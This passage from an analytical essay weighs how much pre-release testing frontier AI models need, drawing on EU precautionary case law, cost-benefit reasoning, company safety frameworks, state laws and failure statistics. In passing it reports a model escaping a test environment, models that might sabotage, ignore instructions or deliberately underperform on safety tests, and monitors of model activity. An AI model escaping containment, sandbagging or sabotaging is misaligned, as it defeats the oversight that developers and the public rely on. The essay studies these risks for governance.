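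The judgment also limits precaution. An authority can't base a measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The authority must have as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are excellent, independent and transparent. It may reject the experts' advice, but only for reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard. Segnana thinks this division of work is right because scientists can describe an uncertain risk but have no democratic mandate to decide whether society should bear it.

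The same court decided a companion case that day about the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, which the Council had banned without consulting the scientific committee. According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could rely on what scientists already knew about other antibiotics and exclude every feed additive that doctors also used on people. A regulator might reason similarly about AI. If several frontier models have given dangerous help with biology, the developer of the next one could hardly insist that the regulator ignore that evidence.

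### Who must produce the evidence

*Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00), which the same court decided two months later, shows that the burden of proof can change during a product's life. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants that doctors had prescribed for years, and the manufacturers successfully challenged the order in court.

The judges ruled that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of the obesity drugs, and that it would have lost even with that power. A company has to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before it gets approval, but while the approval is valid, the authority has to justify withdrawing it. The authority can do this without resolving the scientific uncertainty, but it needs "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about the medicine. The Commission had relied on a new medical consensus that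 obesity drugs should work in the long term, but its data on these drugs were the same as in 1996, when it had let them stay on the market. The Court of Justice later upheld the result because the Commission lacked the power, so it didn't need to rule on the judges' remarks about evidence.

By analogy, a regulator that wanted a frontier model off the market would have a much stronger case with new test results or a serious incident than with a shift in expert opinion alone. But *Artegodan* is an imperfect guide to AI. Regulators approve a medicine before doctors prescribe it, which makes it reasonable to presume for a while that the medicine is safe. Frontier models go through no such approval, so their developers have less claim to that presumption.

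The glyphosate case, *Blaise* (C-616/17), deals with a related worry, that companies test their own products. The Court of Justice's *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019) recounts that French activists damaged cans of weed-killer containing glyphosate in shops in three towns. When charged, the activists argued that the EU's rules for approving pesticides were too weak to satisfy the precautionary principle. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the rules were valid.

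The activists objected, among other things, that manufacturers supplied the studies and that the rules didn't require enough testing for long-term toxicity. The Court of Justice upheld the rules. It accepted that manufacturers should do the tests because they have to prove that their products are harmless, a requirement that helps satisfy the precautionary principle. But the authorities must assess the studies independently and consider other reliable evidence, without automatically giving more weight to the company's studies. They also can't approve a product if nobody has adequately examined its long-term toxicity.

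The court judged the rules as written, so its ruling offers little reassurance if an authority lacks the staff to follow them. The AI Office has this problem. It can let developers run most of the tests, but it needs enough experts to notice when a developer has chosen an easy test or made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

### Precaution still has to be proportionate

In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice considered precaution and proportionality together. The EU had restricted MMT, a metallic fuel additive, and required a warning label on fuel with metallic additives. Afton, which made MMT, alleged that the EU's legislators had made a manifest error, according to Brick Court Chambers' *ECJ rules on validity of the Fuel Quality Directive* (2010).

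Afton lost on both the limits and the labels. The campaign group Transport & Environment attributes the result to the lack of "adequate and reliable data" on the danger to health and car engines (*Strict MMT limit justified, says ECJ*). The Court of Justice held that precaution can justify restrictions when studies can't settle whether a risk exists but real harm remains likely if it does. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must pass the ordinary proportionality test. The restrictions in this case passed, partly because the legislators had limited the additive instead of banning it.

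A regulator can use this kind of intermediate measure for AI as well. If testing leaves serious doubt about a model, the developer might release it first to a few thousand vetted users, or without the abilities that worry the testers, while evaluators gather more evidence.

*Bayer CropScience v Commission* (C-499/18 P) concerned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. In 2013 the Commission restricted three of them after the EU's food safety agency identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer objected that the Commission had acted before scientists completed the assessment. The Court of Justice rejected its appeal in 2021. It held that an authority relying on precaution can't be expected to have an exhaustive risk assessment, because precaution is for situations in which the science is uncertain.

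The chemical company BASF got a different result in a parallel case, when it challenged restrictions the Commission had imposed on its insecticide fipronil, also to protect bees. In 2018 the lower court annulled most of them because the Commission's own communication of 2000 required it to examine the consequences of acting and of not acting, and it had not done so. So an authority may act without knowing how large a risk is, but it must first consider those consequences. If the Commission ordered the deep programme in the worked case, it should state in writing what the extra $95 million would buy, even if it could give only a wide range.

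### When an AI catastrophe is more than hypothetical

No EU court has decided whether an AI catastrophe is "purely hypothetical". The code of practice endorses precaution, but its signatories can't settle what the courts will accept as evidence. *Pfizer* is the best guide. The Council had studies suggesting that resistance could develop in animals and pass to people, and good reason to think that doctors would need the drugs, but it couldn't point to Danish patients whom the additive had harmed. It had some evidence for the main steps, although nobody had observed the whole process.

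For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a measured capability and a plausible way it could cause serious harm. An expert's general feeling that advanced AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough, and neither would a high benchmark score if nobody could explain how the ability might hurt people.

The biological case probably meets this standard. The virology scores of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's precautions are evidence of the capability, and the route to harm is clear. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic would have to obtain the genetic material, do the laboratory work and release the virus. SecureBio's results on DNA-synthesis screening are also evidence about the first of these steps.

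A developer could fairly cite the laboratory trial with novices to argue that the danger is small, although the trial was inconclusive and used older models. The Council won in *Pfizer* even though it faced stronger opposition, from its own scientific committee.

A catastrophe in which a model escapes human control is harder to classify. The first steps are no longer conjecture, because OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. But to kill a million people, a model would also have to gain the means to do enormous damage and keep operating while its developers tried to stop it. There is much less evidence for those steps. A court might well accept the incident as grounds for more tests of hacking and containment, but not for a ban on the next model.

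It is reasonable to require less evidence for testing than for a ban, because testing burdens a developer less. The Commission's communication lists both a research project and binding restrictions as possible precautionary measures, and it would make little sense to require the same evidence for both. Light testing needs almost no justification beyond the model's general ability, and its results can provide the evidence for more demanding measures.

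The court in *Pfizer* said only that a risk involves "some probability" of harm. It gave no minimum, so a probability of 1 in a million is not necessarily too low to count, though a developer might call it hypothetical by any ordinary standard. The court also expected the assessment to cover how serious the harm would be, and it would be odd to dismiss a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths as readily as the same chance of a broken window. But the developer would be right to call the risk hypothetical if the only support for the number is that nobody can prove it is zero.

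### Precaution in the worked case

The forms of precaution require very different things in the worked case. For Sunstein's principle, the table assumes that knock-on damage doubles the loss.

| Form of precaution | Testing required | After deep testing finds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | No particular programme | The developer may release |
| Strong | Deep at every *p* | No release unless the developer can show safety |
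| Sunstein's principle | Standard at the bottom of the range, deep above 1 in 50,000 | Depends on the remaining risk and the benefits |
| EU law | Up to deep, while serious doubt remains and more testing can reduce it | Release, perhaps with limits and later review |

Doubling the loss under Sunstein's principle gives the same answer as applying a disproportion factor of 2 under British law, but the reasons differ. British law gives extra weight to safety in general, while Sunstein gives it to disasters whose full damage is easy to underestimate. If only 50 people could die, the disproportion factor would still apply, but most of Sunstein's argument for the extra weight would not.

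Strong precaution requires deep testing even if *p* is really 1 in a million, in which case the programme costs about 16 times the harm it prevents. It may then forbid the release even if the result is clean. If "safe" means a chance of disaster below 1 in a million, a clean result from the deep programme isn't enough, because the remaining risk could still be as high as 1 in 5,000.

If the programme flags the model, the position is worse. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Once the developer knows it has one of these, the estimated chance of disaster rises from *p* to ten times *p*. Safeguards that remove 80% of the risk bring it down to twice *p*, which is still higher than the estimate before testing. A strict regulator would therefore refuse a flagged model even after the developer had added every safeguard in the worked case.

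Under the EU version, as the cases suggest it would work, the developer starts with light testing and continues as long as serious doubt remains and another test could reduce it. A clean result from standard testing leaves roughly half the original risk, or up to 1 in 2,000. With a million lives at stake, that is still serious doubt, and the deep programme would reduce it substantially, so the developer has to run it. After a clean result from the deep programme, some doubt remains, but none of the three programmes can reduce it further, so the duty to test ends. The regulator then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, limit the release or prevent it.

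Under proportionality, a developer with good evidence that *p* is close to 1 in a million, the bottom of the range, could show that the deep programme costs far more than it is worth, and the regulator would have to reconsider. A developer without such evidence would still have to pay for the test.

### Delay can kill too

Sunstein is also precaution's best-known critic. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. The ban in *Pfizer* illustrates the problem because the antibiotics are said to have prevented some diseases in farm animals, so a regulator worried about animal health could have cited precaution as a reason to keep allowing them.

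Holding back a frontier model can be dangerous in the same way. Suppose the model would save 200 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a larger benefit than the worked case allows for, and deep testing would delay it by six weeks. The delay would cause about 23 deaths. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, moving from standard to deep testing saves an expected 24 lives, so the two nearly cancel out. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, it saves an expected two to three, and the delay causes more deaths than the testing prevents. The fourth premise of the precautionary argument is too simple because those 23 deaths are just as irreversible as deaths in an epidemic.

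This is a decisive objection to any rule that considers only the danger of releasing a model. It is much weaker against Sunstein's own principle and the EU version, which both require a comparison with the risks of not releasing it. A developer can often reduce the harm from delay by giving medical researchers early access while testing continues. And a society can recover from 23 deaths but may not recover from a million, so someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes could reasonably accept the delay even when the expected deaths are equal. But they should say that they are applying this extra weight, because those 23 people would have a reasonable complaint if nobody had counted them.

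### Knowing when to stop

Critics also complain that testing can never be finished under a precautionary approach. A clean result can always be explained by a poor test, and there is always another prompt to try. Defenders of strong precaution have no good answer to this for tail risks, because no practical number of tests can prove that a very rare disaster won't happen.

Even the EU's approval system for medicines doesn't demand that kind of proof. The court explained in *Artegodan* that an authority may accept more harm from a medicine that does more good. Patients with a fatal cancer can therefore get drugs that would be unacceptable for a headache. If a regulator had to approve frontier models, it could likewise ask whether a model's benefits justify the risk that testing can't remove.

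Under the EU version of precaution, testing stops when more of it would add too little. For instance, a regulator could reasonably excuse the developer from the $1 billion programme described earlier, because one more percentage point of sensitivity would hardly change the doubt. The decision is harder when a test is expensive but might reduce the doubt considerably. "Serious doubt" is then as vague as the "adequate" confidence that Mougan and colleagues want evaluators to reach. A regulator can clarify the standard by announcing before each round which results would end the testing and which would lead to more.

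### The most frightening disaster

Sunstein also argues that precaution seems to give clear advice, even though it logically forbids everything, because people apply it only to the dangers they can easily picture. An engineered epidemic is easy to picture, so a regulator that follows public fear might spend its whole testing budget on biology and miss a less dramatic route to a disaster of the same size, such as a model that quietly inserts flaws into the software that hospitals and power grids use.

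The Commission's communication gives some support to this worry, since it directs decision-makers to take account of public fears. It also requires scientific evaluation and consistent treatment of comparable risks, and the *Pfizer* judgment requires independent experts. These rules help, but experts can also be drawn to vivid dangers, and they find it easier to assess a risk when a good test for it already exists.

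A regulator can guard against this by asking the same questions about every risk on its list: what the model can do, how that could lead to mass harm, and how much another test would reveal. It should also set aside some of the budget for dangers that nobody has yet measured. Otherwise, an untested risk would produce no evidence, and the regulator would keep dismissing it as hypothetical.

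## The capability-threshold reading

On the capability-threshold reading, a developer should test a model more deeply as it becomes able to do more, because evaluators can measure a model's abilities but not the chance of a disaster that has never happened. For example, two biologists may never agree on whether the chance that a frontier model contributes to an epidemic is 1 in a thousand or 1 in a million, but they can ask the model to fix a failed virology experiment and agree on whether it succeeded.

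Ability is also a precondition for the worst kinds of misuse. A model that gets basic virology wrong won't help anyone make a virus, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how many people would try. A developer that uses capability thresholds can reserve its few biologists for the models that need them, and it knows early on roughly which tests it will have to run.

The approach works less well against a model's own misbehaviour. Two models can be equally good at hacking while only one of them ignores its instructions, and a test of hacking ability won't tell them apart.

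### Screening first

Hospitals use the same method when they give a cheap blood test to thousands of people and a biopsy only to those with a suspicious result. For AI models, it has three stages:

1. The developer runs cheap tests on every model. If a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous, testing stops.
2. If the results are worrying or inconclusive, the developer moves on to task-based tests, red-teaming or uplift trials.
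3. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of dangerous ability, the developer adds stronger safeguards before releasing it or, for the gravest dangers, before training it further.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was the first to propose company policies built on capability thresholds. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. For companies not yet at the frontier, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template that begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and adds the full set of measures for more capable models.

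The second stage depends heavily on how a developer treats inconclusive results. If it waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold before testing further, any weakness in its tests becomes a reason to test less. OpenAI took the safer course in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early results, the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. That was enough to trigger further tests and tighter controls.

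### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set fixed amounts for some of its testing. It called for a full round of evaluations every three months, the use of 1% of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold safety margin in scale between the tested model and the threshold. It also tied each level of ability to a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

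In October 2024, the company replaced the 1% figure and the sixfold margin with more general requirements, including one to match the effort it expected from attackers. It also extended the interval between full rounds of evaluations from three months to six. It had found that the three-month cycle led staff to repeat tests instead of improving them, that specific methods soon went out of date, and that the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that, under the old rules, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, out of some tests.

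These are good reasons to change the numbers, but weaker reasons to remove two of them. The 1% figure was arbitrary, but an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic met it. Although "the effort we expect from attackers" is a better goal, checking whether Anthropic has met it is much harder.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. It has four capability thresholds, and for each one Anthropic recommends what every frontier developer should be able to show.

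| Threshold | What the model can do | What a developer should argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need for a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The same for well-resourced attackers |
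| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The model won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Neither users, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

Under the old policy, crossing a threshold triggered a list of controls. Now a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, by whatever means. Anthropic found the lists too rigid for abilities that don't exist yet, and it admits that it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also acknowledges that one company's strong argument may look weak to another. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

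The recommendations don't bind Anthropic unconditionally because of its competitors. The company separately lists what it plans to do itself. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". They would have some reason to be, since it is easier to hold a company to a promise to pause than to a promise to argue well.

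The new policy's main product is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

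These rules specify when Anthropic has to explain itself, but not how much testing must support the explanation. In the worked case, a Risk Report could be based on light, standard or deep testing. Outside experts might object to a thin report, but the policy requires an external review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

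The company's experience with an earlier version of the research threshold suggests why it moved in this direction. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish and more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain result. The episode also suggests that a threshold is least useful as a guide when a model is close to it.

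### OpenAI and the first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving novices meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

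Frequent releases leave little time for slow tests, so OpenAI relies on evaluations that it can repeat easily and checks them with periodic "deeper dives". An easily repeated test can gradually stop measuring the danger accurately, and repeating it won't reveal the problem. The deeper dives help only if OpenAI runs them often enough to catch this decline before the next dangerous model arrives.

The framework also limits what OpenAI tracks to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts less mature concerns, such as the possibility that a model deliberately does badly on safety tests, in a separate category for research. This is practical, because nobody can apply a threshold to something they can't measure. It also means that the most uncertain risks get the least routine testing, although they have the strongest case for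 precaution.

Astra was the first model to reach a Critical threshold. A model crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how testers reached that conclusion.

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100%, which showed that the benchmark was too easy to measure the model's full ability. Some of the flaws might also have appeared in its training data. OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.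 Finally, in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an account with few privileges.

This is how tiered testing should work. The easy test gave a warning but was inconclusive, so OpenAI spent more on a harder test, and then on experts. The case also suited the method, because evaluators can test hacking much more directly than biological harm.

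In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking, and restricted its most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies rarely credit a fix to an evaluation in public, so this is good evidence that announcing a threshold in advance can make a test result harder to ignore.

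It is less clear that the framework's halt rule worked as written. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on August 18 that its largest training run was on hold, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls. The large run resumed on August 28. OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on September 1, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. By then, OpenAI had specified safeguards it considered sufficient, which ends the halt under its rule. But the company decided both when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the rule restrained it.

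A threshold also fails to protect people if the developer misjudges which side of it a model is on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI has since required monitoring of all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

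In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases tend to come after the model is finished. It would also change what triggers the work, since developers would have to document why they think a run is safe before any test had found a dangerous ability. The new framework was still unfinished then, and OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

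### Google DeepMind's checks between versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, gives the most detail on when a developer can skip a full assessment. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks, which need less demanding measures. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described the framework as a way to address risks in proportion to their severity.

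Google DeepMind does a full assessment of every new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small number of trusted testers. For later versions, it first looks at evidence that is easy to gather, including the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its specialised tests. It requires a new full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

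Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to allow for the progress a model may make before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and decides on a response, usually stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead.

Letting developers adjust a capability threshold is reasonable, because a threshold that harmless models keep crossing wastes experts' time. But a developer under pressure to release a model will also be tempted to raise the threshold. It would be safer to require somebody outside the team releasing the model to approve the change and publish the reason.

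The three companies' rules differ more in their triggers than in the amount of testing they guarantee.

| Company | What triggers more work | Fixed amount of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A release significantly more capable than any model already analysed; significantly riskier internal models; a regular Risk Report | None, although Risk Reports follow a fixed schedule |
| OpenAI | Signs that a model may have reached High or Critical; periodic deeper dives | None |
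| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model; a materially more capable version; an alert threshold | None |

A developer could therefore follow any of these frameworks and still choose between a $5 million programme and a $100 million one.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators must first decide which developers have to test at all, and they can't base that decision on a model's dangerous abilities because those are unknown before testing. The AI Act instead uses the amount of computation used in training, and presumes systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training finishes, and it doesn't depend on which prompts a tester happened to try.

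California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much extra training as before, so a dangerous model could in future fall below either threshold. A small model trained mainly on biological data might do so already. The code of practice's drafters also warned that hundreds of harmless models may eventually exceed the European threshold. That would be tolerable if crossing it led only to a cheap screening test, but it triggers the Act's full evaluation duties. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing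 power, which covers some of the dangerous models below the threshold if somebody notices them in time.

Both state laws also define the disaster they aim to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

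OpenAI's own definition of severe harm is much narrower, starting at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the catastrophic risks in SB 53 and the systemic risks in the AI Act. Anthropic also keeps the statutory definition out of its main policy and covers it in a separate compliance framework.

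Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses whether its models reach them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it must report serious safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act has similar requirements, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

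Neither law specifies how sensitive the tests must be or how much a developer must spend on them. Their definitions of catastrophe don't settle either question, because a model that could kill 60 people and one that could kill a million both exceed the threshold, and the developer has the same legal duties for each.

The laws mostly make companies keep promises they write themselves. According to GovAI, the company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. This spared legislators from inventing methods for a field that changes every few months, but it gives developers a reason to promise less. If the developer in the worked case promises deep testing but runs only the standard programme, it saves $95 million and risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. It could avoid even that risk by promising only "appropriate testing" in its framework.

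Outside auditors could make such vagueness harder to sustain. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

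The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has finalised the standards. An auditor can check whether experts got the 20 business days of testing a company promised, but if the company promised a strong argument, the auditor has to judge that argument, which takes scarcer skills and leads to more disputes. Anthropic already commissions a review roughly once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

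### Tiering in the worked case

Under the threshold reading, the developer's decision does not depend on *p*. The developer runs the light programme first and moves on to deeper testing if that programme flags the model or leaves real doubt, whether *p* is 1 in a million or 1 in a thousand.

Light testing flags only 10% of dangerous models. If the developer stops testing after a clean result, the other 90% never get the deep testing that might have caught them. Tiered testing then reduces expected harm by at most 8%, the same as light testing alone, while deep testing of every model would reduce it by 64%. If *p* is 1 in a thousand, the difference is $5.6 billion in expected harm for a single model.

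A developer can catch more dangerous models by lowering the score that triggers deeper testing, but the screen will then flag more harmless models too. The next table shows a hypothetical case with 100 models to assess, 10 of them dangerous. In the first tiered row, the screen flags 10% of dangerous models and no harmless ones. In the second, it flags 99% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones.

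| Approach | Models that get deep testing | Total cost | Dangerous models caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep testing for all | 100 | $10 billion | 8 |
| Tiered, weak screen | 1 | $120 million | 1 |
| Tiered, strong screen | About 37 | About $3.7 billion | About 8 |

The strong screen saves almost two thirds of the money while keeping almost all of the protection. Tiering works only if the first test would almost certainly flag a dangerous model. False alarms are acceptable at that stage because the deeper tests can correct them, but no later step would catch a dangerous model that the first test missed.

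So the screen should clear a model only on evidence that it is clearly too weak to be dangerous, and send every other model on for further testing. Easy tasks suit this because failing one is strong evidence of weakness. A developer that instead uses a difficult test with a high pass mark, and treats any lower score as reassuring, is using the weak screen in the table.

The same reasoning applies to each later stage. Suppose the strong screen is in place, but the developer runs deep testing only on models that the standard programme has also flagged. Standard testing misses half of all dangerous models, so that half would never get deep testing. Intermediate tests help show where a model is dangerous, but a clean result shouldn't cancel deep testing unless the intermediate tests are nearly as sensitive as the first screen.

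OpenAI monitors its own models in a similar way, on a much smaller scale. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every word or fragment of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. A first stage that checks everything can use a lot of computing in total, even when each check uses little.

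A strong screen saves little testing for a frontier model. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice as high as human experts on difficult virology questions, so any screen designed to clear only weak models would flag it. Such a screen will usually flag each new frontier model too, so it will mostly reduce testing for smaller models and minor updates. The model in the worked case is at the frontier, so the developer would have to run the deep programme.

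Deep testing is the right answer if *p* is 1 in a thousand, but if *p* is really 1 in a million, it costs far more than it is worth. Under the Hand formula or the British test, good evidence that *p* is low would excuse the developer from deep testing. The threshold reading would not, because the only part of the danger it considers is the model's ability. For instance, if governments made DNA-synthesis companies screen every order reliably, an epidemic would become less likely, but the model would be just as capable and the developer would have to do just as much testing. A good framework would therefore let developers revise a threshold when the world outside the model changes.

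### The judgement inside a threshold

Nobody can find the right threshold by measurement alone. A test can show that a model solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems, but somebody still has to decide whether deep testing should start at 40% or at 80%. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, a judgment that thresholds seemed to make unnecessary.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds, on the ground that such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That inference is sound only if the threshold is well placed and the test is reliable. In the worked case, if only a small share of models are dangerous, a light test that places a model below the threshold lowers the chance of disaster only from 10 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000.

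The hidden judgement can be expressed as a number. Suppose a developer gives standard testing to models just below a certain score and deep testing to models just above it. On the cost-benefit reading, that makes sense only if *p* rises past about 1 in 25,000 at that score. If the developer gives safety ten times as much weight as money, the figure is about 1 in 250,000. A developer that has never estimated *p* is still acting as if it had, and outsiders can't tell which estimate or weight the threshold reflects.

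*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified a capability at which they would pause development.

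The graders assessed written policies, and a company may do better or worse than its documents, so low marks on such a scale don't prove that its models are dangerous. The scores also predate Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current policies, but neither of those policies gives a numerical limit for catastrophic risk. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026 and found weaknesses in both the evidence and the policy.

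Defenders of thresholds can reply that most safety rules contain an unstated judgement of this kind. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour reflects a decision about how many deaths are acceptable for the sake of faster journeys, and drivers can obey it without knowing the calculation. A clear line is also easier to enforce than a duty to weigh everything, especially for a small regulator. These are real advantages, but governments can count the deaths on a road and lower the limit if there are too many. For a disaster that has never happened, regulators will have no such record to show that a threshold is too high until the disaster occurs.

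A developer could make up for some of this by publishing the reasoning behind each threshold: the route to harm, the ability that would make it possible, and the range of *p* it considers acceptable just below the line. Outsiders could then challenge the judgement before the developer relied on it. But this would reopen the argument about *p*. The two biologists can accept the same threshold if they don't have to explain why, even though one believes a model just below it is a thousand times as dangerous as the other does.

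## What tests can show about rare harms

All four readings depend on another test being able to reveal something. A test that can't reveal anything doesn't justify any burden under the Hand formula or British safety law. It also can't reduce the doubt that justifies precaution or show which side of a capability threshold a model is on.

Whether more testing helps depends on why the disaster is rare. The model may behave dangerously only once in millions of uses. It may have a dangerous ability that anyone can bring out by asking, but that hardly anybody wants to misuse. Or it may fail often, but only under conditions that have not yet arisen.

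### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *q* each time someone uses it, and evaluators run *n* independent trials. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *q*, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To find the highest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so:

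*q* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. This means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million uses. Evaluators would need about 30 million trials without seeing the behaviour to rule out a rate that high. But if people use the model a billion times a day, the behaviour occurs about 100 times a day.

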